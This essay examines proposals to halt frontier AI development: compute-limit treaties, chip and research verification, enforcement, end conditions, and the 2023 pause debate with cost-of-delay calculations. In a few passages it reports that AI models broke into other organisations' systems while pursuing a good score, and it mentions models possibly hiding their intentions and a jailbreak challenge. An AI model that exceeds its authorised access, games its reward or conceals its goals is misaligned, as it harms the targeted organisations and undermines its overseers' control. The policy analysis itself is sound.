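Maas argued that people underestimate how often societies hold technologies back, but he was cautious about applying this to AI. In his cases of unilateral restraint, the technology often needed a long period of development, its payoff was uncertain, and nobody could profit from the intermediate steps. Restraint was also easier if a single institution controlled the work or if the public disliked it. He thought these features were weaker or absent in AI, and that AI also lacks many of the features that have made coordinated weapons bans possible.

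The nuclear-powered aircraft shows why intermediate profits matter. A half-built nuclear bomber was worth nothing, so the project needed officials to keep believing in the finished aircraft. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each model while they work on the next. This part of Maas's argument has become stronger since he wrote, which was before the release of ChatGPT. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in early 2023, and by November 2026 Anthropic's shares were trading publicly.

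A halt could let companies keep selling their current products, which makes it easier to accept than a ban on all AI. But companies would lose their next models, and with them much of the growth that investors have paid for.

The public may be more willing than the companies to accept limits on AI. Finke thinks surveys make public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain, but there is little data from most other countries. Support in a survey is also weaker than the aversion that led European supermarkets to remove GM ingredients, because people who favour limits on AI still use it.

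### When one failure is too many

Korzekwa was somewhat more hopeful. He expected social norms to have some power over AI, as they had over reactors and medical experiments, and thought the world would be much safer if people saw it as villainous to build AI in defiance of regulations. But in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a retitled version of his summary, he gave several reasons why norms might not be enough.

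Climate scientists discouraged geoengineering when hardly anyone worked on it, whereas AI already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers on it. Regulators would also find it hard to distinguish dangerous AI training from ordinary computing. A nuclear plant is recognisable early in its construction, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine. Limits on the use of reactors slowed their development, but similar limits might not slow AI, because companies may be able to develop dangerous systems without releasing them.

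His most serious worry was that preventing most dangerous AI systems might not be enough. For someone concerned about nuclear waste, two power stations are about twice as bad as one, so a rule that prevents most of them achieves most of the benefit. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, rules as effective as those on nuclear power would still be inadequate.

If ten groups could break a halt, and each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any year, the chance of at least one violation over ten years would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. For most technologies, one violation in a decade would be an excellent record. If cheaper computing meant that 30 groups could break the halt, the chance would rise to about 95 per cent. A violation would not necessarily be a disaster, because other countries might stop the violator before it finished. But a halt would need both very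 good compliance and a quick response.

The danger also gives governments a reason to cooperate. As Grace argued, nobody gains from building something that destroys them. For this reason, Scher and colleagues predict that leaders would agree to a halt if they understood the risk, but they concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to do so.

### What a binding halt would ban

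Scher and colleagues, on MIRI's technical governance team, have drafted a treaty that would restrict both computing power and research. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

Under the treaty, nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions, such as for medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests.

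The main limit is deliberately low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the proposed limit with those in three other proposals: *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

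| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | 10²² |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | No figure given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |

The strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of a thousand, which reflects how little anyone knows about where the danger begins.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would halt AI development much later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes it as an agreement that the United States and China reach in 2029, followed by a pause from 2035 to 2040, once AI matches top human experts. Each country would declare its computing power and make its research transparent, and developers could train models only in data centres that inspectors had audited.

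Plan A would let people benefit from much more capable systems, which might also help with safety research. Scher and colleagues object to waiting because inspectors would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. Once a model can do AI research, running it may be enough to produce a better one.

Their own draft may already face this problem. In August 2025, they judged that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. A year later, Amodei wrote that AI was doing much of the work of building its successors. If he is right, a treaty signed now would have to require monitoring of how people use existing models. That is more invasive, and nobody yet knows how to do it reliably.

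### Why a fixed limit weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed limit on training computation permits stronger models every year. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take 10²⁵/*g*ⁿ operations after *n* years.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold gains a year from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). That study estimated that the required computing power halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to yearly gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The table also includes sixfold gains, a little above that range. Its last column uses Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster their draft would leave unmonitored, can perform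 10²² operations in 7.3 days.

| Yearly gain | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 20 years |
| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ | 9 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²² | 1 month |

With threefold annual gains, a limit of 10²⁵ would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²³ after three years to keep blocking models as capable as those it blocked at the start. With sixfold gains, it would have to fall to 4.6 × 10²², and a 16-chip cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025 could train such a model in a month if the chips had enough memory, which they may not.

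Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could make a limit obsolete with little warning.

In response, the draft treaty would let its technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days without its governing council's approval. But each reduction would bring more people under the rules, until inspectors had to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues consider that undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they also want to stop the research that produces the gains. The draft would restrict research into better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for training across many scattered sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of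 AI chips.

The research ban would probably slow the gains even if some people broke it. The estimate of threefold gains comes from years when thousands of researchers worked openly and could test their ideas on large computers. Nobody has measured the rate when such work is illegal. The table therefore shows what would happen if compute were limited but research were not, which is a good reason not to rely on a compute limit alone.

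### Finding hidden chips

Under the draft treaty, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility, and would then update their registers at least every 90 days. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. They could check what the chips were doing by using cameras, measuring electricity use, and rerunning some of the declared work to see whether the results matched.

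They could also partly solve Korzekwa's problem of telling one data centre from another. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange much more data than answering users' questions does. Connecting the chips with slow cables would therefore prevent most training. If inspectors still couldn't be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

None of this works on chips that inspectors don't know about, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail first. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a supermarket or hotel. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

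Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. This is a single study with few small facilities, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the owners of these buildings weren't trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out secret sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100 chips.

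Satellites alone can't enforce the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, because they reliably detect only clusters more than 600 times the size of its monitoring threshold of 16 H100s. A cluster just above the threshold would take about two years to reach the limit, so missing one would not be a disaster. But a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach it in about 12 days if the chips worked equally well together.

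Scher and colleagues would rely on national authorities to find the smaller clusters through sales records, mandatory reporting, whistleblowers and police investigations. These methods should work well against a company hiding chips from its government, but are much weaker against a government hiding them from other countries, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that hidden capacity would matter mainly when an agreement begins, because inspectors could track all chips made after that. Reaching an agreement earlier would therefore leave fewer chips to find.

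### Checking researchers

Research is harder to monitor than chips because a small group could make progress with ordinary equipment. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing AI researchers, tracking where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors in organisations whose permitted work is close to banned research. They also propose offering whistleblowers money and asylum. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier progress. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

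*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to verify a ban on frontier AI research without deciding exactly what the ban should cover. The paper notes that researchers need computing power to test ideas and that few people can advance the frontier, both of which help inspectors. It also predicts that AI will automate much of the research, which would make interviews and employment records less useful. Inspectors can ask why a leading scientist has disappeared from public life, but they would have no similar clue if copies of a model were doing the research.

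Starting in 1940, nuclear physicists kept their results out of journals for years, but most of them feared a German bomb and wanted the secrecy to work. An AI treaty would have to restrain researchers who think the danger is exaggerated. Making frontier AI research illegal would probably still discourage most of them, because they want normal careers and need employers with many chips.

### Who would enforce it

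The draft treaty would give most of the power to a council initially consisting of the United States and China. A technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the rules, and either country could veto its decisions. Each government would punish violators at home. Members could use diplomacy and economic sanctions against other countries, then stronger measures to disrupt a dangerous project.

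The council can approve inspections of suspected violations, but its active decisions require both members to agree. On their own, these rules would let either country block an inspection of itself, as the Soviet Union could block action on biological weapons in the Security Council. Scher and colleagues reduce this danger by encouraging both countries to keep using their own satellites and spies. A country that found a violation could act without the other's consent, but would risk a conflict between nuclear powers.

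Other countries would have a strong reason to join an agreement to halt frontier AI, because members would not sell AI chips or the machines to make them to countries outside it. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with non-members. It would not be enough for only the United States and China to stop. Scher and colleagues think the next developer would catch up in a couple of years.

Finke mentions another arrangement, in which each country would hold a digital key to the others' chips and could shut them down by withholding it. That would be much stronger than a promise of sanctions. Scher and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough. They cite a 2024 estimate that ideal security features would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of little progress. Until those features exist, inspectors would need to be physically present.

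Koopmanschap and Barten do not address how governments should respond to a detected violation, or whether political objections would defeat an agreement before technical ones did. Scher and colleagues would reach a full treaty in stages, starting with measures to increase trust and transparency. Part of the first stage could resemble the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, but that channel involves no inspections or limits.

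### How much time there would be to respond

Gan modelled what happens when two countries pause and one secretly resumes. In his main example, the second country is six months behind the leader but gets 81 per cent of its initial progress by learning from the leader's advances. If the leader stops, there is less and less to learn, so the second country needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

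Computing power continues to grow during the pause, doubling every six months in the example, so a country that began cheating later would catch up faster. If it began after 24 months, it would need only 5.7 months to catch up, and the other side would have less time to notice and respond. Preventing this would take more monitoring, which would eventually cost more than the pause was worth to the countries paying for it.

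| Assumption | Cooperation remains worthwhile until |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |

None of these would last through the five-year pause in Plan A. The exact months deserve little weight, because Gan invented the countries' payoffs and took several other inputs from the AI Futures Project's own scenario. He also counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman thought its greatest drawback was that inspectors might learn military information, and including that could make cooperation even harder.

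The result's dependence on computing power is more useful, because governments could change how much computing power is available. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the council limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest growth. In Gan's model, such a limit would slow or nearly stop the loss of response time. His result is therefore a strong argument against a pause that restricts training but lets companies stockpile chips.

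Governments could gain even more time by destroying AI chips and closing the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because people would lose the use of existing AI, and because they think monitoring can work. If inspectors cannot find hidden clusters, the case for reducing the number of chips becomes stronger.

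### When it would end

Scher and colleagues want a halt to last until the danger has passed, which they think could take decades. They leave the details open, but possible conditions for ending the halt include a field of alignment research that has been solving problems for years, agreement among experts that its methods work on superintelligence, good controls on misuse, and a cautious international project to develop AI.

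Finke surveyed eight earlier agreements or pairs of agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none defined a successful outcome that would end the agreement. They mostly specified how a dissatisfied member could leave. This was a minor omission for treaties that most members wanted to keep permanently. It matters more for an agreement to halt AI, because many supporters of a halt expect people to build advanced systems eventually.

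He recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. If governments couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the halt for two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances a country could withdraw with four months' notice. He chose four months because nobody had built a frontier data centre in less time, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began building one.

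A fixed date for ending the halt is easy to verify, but reaching it doesn't show that AI has become safe, and companies could spend the final year preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge safety more directly, though governments might disagree with its conclusions and would be reluctant to be bound by them. Finke also considers ending the halt after a period without AI accidents. He points out that someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an accident on purpose, and that a good record with weak models is little evidence about stronger ones.

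A technical test would be more objective, but it could mislead. For example, Anthropic offered rewards to people who could make a protected AI system answer ten harmful questions. The testers spent about 3,000 hours in total, and none got it to answer all ten. In February 2025 the company opened a similar challenge with eight levels to the public, and four people passed all eight within a week.

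## Whether halting AI would do more good than harm

A halt might leave the world worse off even if governments could enforce it and agree on when to end it. Effective altruists argued about this in September 2023, when Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI. *Debate series* (2023) lists eleven participants, including Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI, Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI and David Manheim of the research organisation ALTER.

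In *Pause For Thought*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander summarises a debate about pausing AI. He reports that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause would help, partly because they meant different things by the word. The organisers couldn't find anyone to defend the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had requested in an open letter in March 2023, although several participants had signed the letter.

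### Four kinds of halt

The objections apply differently to a unilateral pause, a coordinated pause of fixed length, a halt that lasts until developers meet some standard, and a permanent ban.

Alexander described a more careful version of the unilateral pause, which he called "surgical". The leading developer would continue until dangerous AI was close, then pause and use its lead for safety research. If the West were two years ahead of China, it could stop for just under two years. This would be difficult because nobody knows exactly how large the lead is or when dangerous AI is close.

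Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued against the pause she thought governments would adopt, in which some Western countries restricted training but not the development of better chips. Manheim called this a straw man. He wanted countries to start monitoring computing power and restricting dangerous models immediately, as a first step towards an international agreement. Belrose replied, correctly, that calling a national pause a stop-gap doesn't guarantee that a global agreement will follow. Anyone who proposes a stop-gap should explain what would happen if the agreement never came. Belrose also opposed a global pause that worked, but for different reasons.

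### Losing the lead to less careful developers

Grace summarised Alexander's 2022 objection that people who campaign for slower AI have the most influence in the United States and over the friendliest, most careful companies. If those companies slow down, the objection goes, reckless developers elsewhere will build advanced AI first, and the outcome will depend on those developers' competence and values. Belrose added that the least cautious researchers could work remotely for laboratories in countries without a pause, whose governments would see a chance to get ahead.

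Grace replied that other governments have their own reasons for caution, since any rational government should worry about losing power to machines. Many countries might therefore adopt similar rules without a treaty, but only if their governments also believed in the danger.

The company pauses of 2026 were too short to test the objection that a pause lets rivals catch up. A unilateral pause of two years would probably erase the American lead over China, which Amodei put at a year at most. A pause that included every developer able to catch up would avoid this problem.

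### Sudden progress after a pause

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that a slowdown would create an overhang, meaning a stock of better chips and training methods that developers had not yet fully used. When the slowdown ended, developers could improve their models very quickly, leaving less time to find the faults in one generation before the next arrived. Belrose thought almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps of this kind.

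She expected the computing power that a dollar buys to keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty, but only 15 per cent more after six months, so cheaper hardware is a much stronger objection to a long halt than to a short one. But companies can also stockpile chips. If total computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model of a pause, even a short halt creates a considerable overhang.

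Governments could limit chip production as well as training, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would, and then lift the limits gradually. Belrose doubted they would do either. Many industries use the same chips, and politicians would face pressure to end the pause quickly once other countries began to catch up.

Nobody has observed a large AI overhang, because the halts of 2026 were too short and too partial to create one. Belrose also assumed that progress would be gradual without a pause. That assumption looks less certain now that, by Amodei's account, AI does much of the work of building its successors. If that work speeds up sharply, a pause might interrupt a sudden jump in progress rather than cause one.

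### Whether safety researchers need the newest models

Belrose argued that people make complex systems safe by testing them and correcting what goes wrong. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to test. In her view, the theories they developed then achieved very little and left behind some misleading ideas. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions by limiting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4.

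She also thought the methods used in 2023 were working. Researchers can read and change every connection in an artificial neural network, which they can't do with a brain. The usual training process adjusts those connections to improve the model's performance, and she expected it to remove any secret plan to harm people, because such a plan would not help the model earn approval.

Rafael Harth, a commenter, replied that the failure of the older theories was no evidence that the newer methods would succeed, and that training might teach a model to play a nicer character without changing its goals. Belrose acknowledged that the remaining question was whether good behaviour in training would carry over to new situations. She thought it would, and put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment at 1 to 2 per cent.

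The closest thing to a test of that belief came in 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had tried hard to train their models to behave well, so these failures count against her confidence. They are weaker evidence of the secret plans she discussed, since OpenAI's agents seem to have been pursuing a good score rather than power over people.

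Her claim that researchers need strong models has held up better. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 rests on the same claim, though he runs a company that builds such models. But this claim supports pausing later, and researchers can keep studying existing models while nobody trains new ones. During its September pause, for example, OpenAI used AI agents to search its own systems for security flaws.

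### The power needed to enforce a halt

Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that halting AI for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. He relied on an estimate that developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million at the time he wrote. The price of computing had halved every two or three years since 1945, so if a ban made chips about ten times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase within a decade. Stopping people from discovering better training methods would mean policing research and speech.

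Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 per cent if a global pause worked. Manheim objected that she hadn't distinguished a world agency with military powers from an ordinary treaty with inspectors. He pointed out that countries had contained nuclear weapons fairly well without creating a world government.

Alexander thought it silly to worry about a world dictatorship, because global treaties usually fail when countries don't sign them or the rules don't work. He expected voters to abandon a ban once it affected their laptops, which would make tyranny less likely but would also end the halt. When he entered drastic limits on computing power into an online forecasting model, the predicted arrival of transformative AI moved from 2040 to 2070 at the latest.

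The disagreement depends heavily on guesses about how much a pause would reduce the risk of AI catastrophe and how much it would increase the risk of permanent tyranny. The comparisons here assume that the two outcomes are equally bad. By Belrose's estimates, a successful global pause could remove at most 2 percentage points of risk from misalignment and would add at least 30 from tyranny. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent. If a pause halved that, it would be worth having as long as it added less than 10 points of risk from tyranny. Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers. But treaties such as Scher and colleagues' would begin with inspections of chip factories and data centres, which are much less intrusive than watching every citizen. The danger Barnett described comes later, if governments try to maintain the halt after the equipment needed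 to develop frontier AI has become cheap.

A badly designed pause could concentrate power much sooner. Bostrom (2026) warned in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if governments exempted national security from the pause, AI work would move from companies to the military, with less openness and democratic oversight.

### When a temporary halt becomes permanent

Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10 to 50 per cent. He meant legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end. One of his examples is Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which the government had intended to last only three months. Governments also turned a 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests into a treaty five years later.

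He also gave examples of moratoriums that ended, including the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research and a 2014 halt to experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. His examples show that both outcomes happen, but not how often each does.

His argument about AI itself is more persuasive. If a law required companies to prove that a model was safe, they might be unable to do so for decades, because the model might be hiding its intentions. Meanwhile, the overhang would grow and make governments more afraid to end the halt. Some people would accept this outcome. One commenter thought that even a modest chance of learning how to build AI safely would justify a pause of decades.

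Manheim came to agree that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but doubted that a rule everyone considered irrelevant would survive indefinitely. Alexander was less sure that such a rule would fail. He suggested that people a century ago would have thought it impossible for California to stop most housebuilding without a police state, yet in his view California has effectively done so.

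The short company pauses of 2026 are weak evidence of how long a government ban would last. A company loses money for as long as it stops, but a regulator can refuse permission for years and suffer little for it, as the review boards for challenge trials show. A fixed expiry date, as in Finke's proposal, would reduce the risk of a ban lasting too long, because governments would have to decide to extend it.

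### Other dangers that AI might reduce

Alexander also thought that without AI, there was a more than 50 per cent chance of human extinction or serious social decline in the next hundred years, mainly because of engineered diseases and failing institutions. He expected advanced AI to change the situation before those dangers became severe. This is an objection to giving up AI permanently, and Alexander thought short, carefully designed pauses could do a lot of good.

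Some arithmetic supports him. A 50 per cent risk from other dangers, spread evenly over a century, would be about 0.7 percentage points a year, so a five-year halt would add about 3.4. The halt would still improve humanity's chances if it reduced the risk from AI from 20 per cent to below about 17. Alexander expected the other dangers to take a few generations to become critical, so the first five years should add less risk than this. The calculation also favours AI by assuming that it would remove those dangers as soon as it arrived.

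The table gives a rough judgement of how much each objection matters for each kind of halt.

| Objection | Unilateral pause | Coordinated pause | Conditional halt | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless developers take the lead | Serious if the pause outlasts the lead | Minor if all capable countries join | Minor if all capable countries join | Serious if anyone can break it |
| Progress is sudden afterwards | Minor, because rivals continue | Serious if chips accumulate | Serious if it lasts for years | None unless the ban fails |
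| Safety research stalls | Minor if the company keeps its models | Minor if the pause is late and short | Serious if research needs stronger models | Matters only if the ban fails |
| Enforcement concentrates power | None | Moderate | Grows with time | Very serious |
| The halt becomes permanent | Minor, because rivals press it to resume | Moderate | Serious if nobody can meet the condition | This is the aim |
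| Other dangers continue | Minor, because others build AI | Minor if short | Grows with time | Very serious |

A short coordinated pause is the easiest kind of halt to defend against these objections, provided it also limits chips, but it is much harder to arrange than a unilateral one.

### What a year of delay costs

A halt also postpones AI's benefits. How much this matters depends on whose interests count.

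In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom concluded that if all future people count, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. In a simplified version of his reasoning, a surviving civilisation lasts a billion years, and every year is equally valuable. Waiting 10 million years loses 1 per cent of that future, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point gains about the same amount. If civilisation lasted longer, the same gain in safety would justify a longer delay.

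*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* identifies four assumptions behind the conclusion:

- Twice as many resources produce twice as much value.
- New people can replace those who die with no moral loss.
- A delay doesn't change how good the eventual civilisation is.
- A benefit is worth the same whenever it comes.

Changing only the last assumption shortens the justified delay enormously. If people value each year 1 per cent less than the year before, a one-year delay loses about 1 per cent of the value of the future, so a percentage point of safety justifies waiting about one year instead of 10 million. Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting because it treats a person's suffering as less important simply for happening later. Barnett was more doubtful about the third assumption. He argued that if human values are fragile enough for AI to ruin them, a million years of cultural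 change might ruin them too.

**If only people now alive count.** About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Assume that safe AI would end all death immediately, that unsafe AI would kill everyone immediately, and that every life counts equally. Let *p* be the risk if developers launch the AI now and *q* the risk if they wait a year. Launching now saves a fraction 1 − *p* of people. Waiting saves 0.9925(1 − *q*), because 0.75 per cent have died in the meantime. The two are equal when

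*p* − *q* = (1 − *p*) × 0.0075/0.9925.

If the risk is low, a year's delay must therefore reduce it by roughly 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. The required reduction is smaller when the risk is high, because many of the people who die during the wait would have died anyway when the AI failed. The last column shows the results if safe AI would prevent only half of all deaths, with the other assumptions unchanged.

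| Risk if launched now | Reduction needed if AI ends all death | Reduction needed if AI prevents half of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.72 points | 0.36 points |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 0.30 points |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.19 points |

By the same method, a five-year halt would need to reduce a 20 per cent risk to about 17 per cent to be worthwhile, even if AI would end all death. That seems achievable if safety research is making steady progress. If it isn't, people die during the delay and the risk doesn't fall. So even someone who cares only about people now alive can support a halt of a few years, but only if they expect it to lower the risk.

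### Bostrom's later calculation

Bostrom returned to the question in 2026 and considered only people now alive. He compared developing superintelligence with risky surgery for a fatal disease, since 170,000 people already die every day. In his first model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its launch, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the risk that everyone dies, launching immediately raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

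That figure compares launching now with never launching, so it is an argument against a permanent ban but not against a delay. It also depends on assuming a very long lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, Bostrom's formula would put the highest acceptable risk at about 33 per cent.

When his models allow waiting, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow. The longest delays come when that research is slow but still useful. If it is very fast, developers soon have what they need, and if it is hopeless, people die during the delay with no gain in safety.

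These models probably exaggerate the harm of short delays. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year. In a world of 8 billion, that is 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. With a 20 per cent risk, a year's wait is worthwhile in his basic model only if it reduces the risk by about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 in the table above. The assumption is more reasonable for delays of several decades, because many people who are young now would be old by then.

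Bostrom then supposes that safety research speeds up once developers have a system with human-level abilities, because they can study it before releasing it. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which resembles Alexander's surgical pause. But Bostrom assumes this speedup rather than deriving it from evidence. Competition might also be fiercest then, and a system able to do AI research could be dangerous even if the company used it only internally.

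The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch than healthy young people, who have time to wait. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people expected ageing to slow by 90 per cent within five years without advanced AI. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimated how likely such a breakthrough was, although it would change his conclusion so much.

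*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis, found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole. Selfish developers who valued their own survival would accept even more risk. If researchers made AI somewhat safer, such developers might launch it sooner, which could cancel some of the benefit.

In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and noted that he had left out the effect on future generations. His 2003 argument was about those generations. The two papers' answers differ by millions of years because he counted different people in each, so the papers are consistent.

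### How supporters later judged the effort

A reviewer who had been hesitant about an early draft of Grace's 2022 essay later thought it had probably been very influential. The reviewer and many others began trying to slow AI down around the time the essay appeared. The reviewer thought most of Grace's arguments were good and ranked the essay among the most important of the year.

The same reviewer was unhappy with what followed, because campaigners had won support mainly by complaining about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to romantic relationships. Those complaints would count against many technologies, and the reviewer believed that technological progress had been the main source of humanity's success. The reviewer thought an alliance with people who had these concerns was probably worthwhile, but worried that it tempted campaigners to adopt their allies' beliefs. This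 worry is reasonable, because a movement that wins support over copyright may end up with a copyright law instead of a halt to AI.

Another reader had found Alexander's objections convincing until they read Grace's essay, but doubted her claim that ordinary people are easy to persuade, because their own friends and family thought the idea was crazy. A different reader opposed slowing AI but recommended the essay. Only a few people chose to comment, so their opinions are weak evidence of how most supporters felt.

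Manheim also changed some of his views after the 2023 debate. A commenter, Gerald Monroe, had offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a powerful, immediately useful technology that the world had effectively banned in the last 150 years. Manheim suggested CFCs and human cloning but admitted that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind. He later wrote that Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued.

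He had also learned that people on the two sides mostly wanted the same things and disagreed about what would happen, which encouraged him. He hoped they would come to agree as evidence accumulated. The evidence since then has moved Amodei, for one, only part of the way. Amodei wants companies to slow down but still opposes a pause.
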